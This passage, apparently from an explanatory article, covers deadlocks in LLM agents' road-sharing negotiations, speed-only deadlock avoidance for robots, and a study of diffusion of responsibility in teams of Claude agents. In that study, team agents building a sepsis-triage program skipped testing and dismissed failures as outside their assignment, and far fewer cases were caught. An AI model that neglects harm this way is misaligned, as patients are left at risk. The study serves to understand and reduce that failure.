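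Even so, 330 of the 1,080 negotiations ended without a deal. The agents' instructions made the largest difference. The two sides agreed about 30 per cent of the time when both were told to get as much road as possible, and at least 99 per cent of the time when both were told to be fair. They also agreed less often when the two groups of vehicles were the same size (58 per cent) than when human-driven vehicles were in the majority (73 per cent) or automated ones were (69 per cent).

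In every failed negotiation, at least one agent responded to pressure or criticism by raising its claim. This happened in fewer than 3 per cent of the successful ones, though those were often shorter, so agents had less opportunity to do it. In one case, the combined claims rose from 105 per cent of the road in the first round to 142 per cent in the last.

In this study, a preset fallback produced a usable division of the road after all 330 failed negotiations, because it depended on the traffic and not on what the agents had claimed. An agent couldn't improve its fallback share by refusing to compromise. The agents bargained for whole groups of vehicles, so the study doesn't show how often two individual cars would deadlock.

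### Limiting how far robots travel before they agree

Robots can also settle who goes first without exchanging messages. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) describes robots that watch one another's movements and stay on their planned paths, adjusting only their speed. Each robot predicts when it and its neighbours will enter and leave the area where their paths cross, and treats an overlap in those times as a conflict.

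Each robot has a number z, which is positive when it should speed up and negative when it should slow down. The number changes according to

τ × dz/dt = −ρz + tanh(uh)

where h is the evidence that the robot should go first or yield, u is how strongly it responds to that evidence, ρ pulls z back towards zero, and τ sets how quickly z changes. If two robots would arrive at exactly the same time, h is zero and neither has a reason to change speed.

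The researchers chose the settings so that a serious conflict makes this tie unstable. If one robot is even slightly ahead, it tends to speed up while the other slows down. This widens the gap between their arrival times, strengthens the evidence and pushes their speeds further apart. Small differences in position, timing or measurement are enough to start this. In two trials with six real robots, the starting positions differed by at most 2.5 centimetres, but the same robot went first in one trial and last in the other.

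The robots must settle the order well before they reach the shared area. Sinhmar and colleagues require each to detect the conflict at a distance of at least

d = vT/ε

where v is its top speed, T is the time allowed for settling the order, and ε is the largest fraction of the distance it may use up in that time. If ε is one-tenth, a car limited to 50 km/h would need 139 metres for a one-second negotiation. For the 9.5 seconds that CoLMIN took on average, it would need 1.3 kilometres. A robot that can't detect conflicts from far enough away has to decide faster or drive more slowly.

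If it is still unclear which robot should go first, the one that would arrive later stays out of the shared area, stopping if necessary. In 250 simulated runs with between 4 and 32 robots, every robot reached its goal without coming too close to another. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover head-on meetings, which robots can't resolve by changing speed alone. It also assumes that every robot follows the same method. A driver who realised that the robots slow down for anyone slightly ahead could speed up to get there first.

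### Who acts when responsibility is shared

Agents working on a shared project can fail to act because each leaves a problem to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can occur even when no agents disagree. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in teams of language-model agents by comparing each team with a single agent running on the same model.

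In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and spending too much. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Reaching 95 per cent meant treating 27 of them, which would have brought the average cost to at least $1,445.

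Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 points with Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore don't reliably predict how a team will do on another.

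Records of the sepsis runs show how teams missed the danger. Their members were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some treated it as outside their assignment. Staying within an assignment is often sensible, but here nobody's assignment covered the whole program.

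The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team and averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting for whether agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain not explained by testing, finding and fixing |
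|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Naming a safety lead closed the gap on average, mostly because more teams tested and repaired their program. The written specification seems instead to have made each programmer more cautious. Using both was the most reliable, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

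It didn't reliably help to tell every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, or to ask them to report concerns to the manager or review one another's work. Naming a lead settles in advance who has to act, as the rules for ships do. The evidence comes only from Claude models, and the agents' failure to test and fix explained the gap less clearly on the news task.

If a team's only safety lead crashes or stalls, the other agents may not be able to tell whether it is still checking the program. This uncertainty is behind the result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. The team therefore needs a named deputy and a time at which the deputy takes over. The team can hold back the program's release until the lead or the deputy approves it, provided nobody is relying on the program yet.
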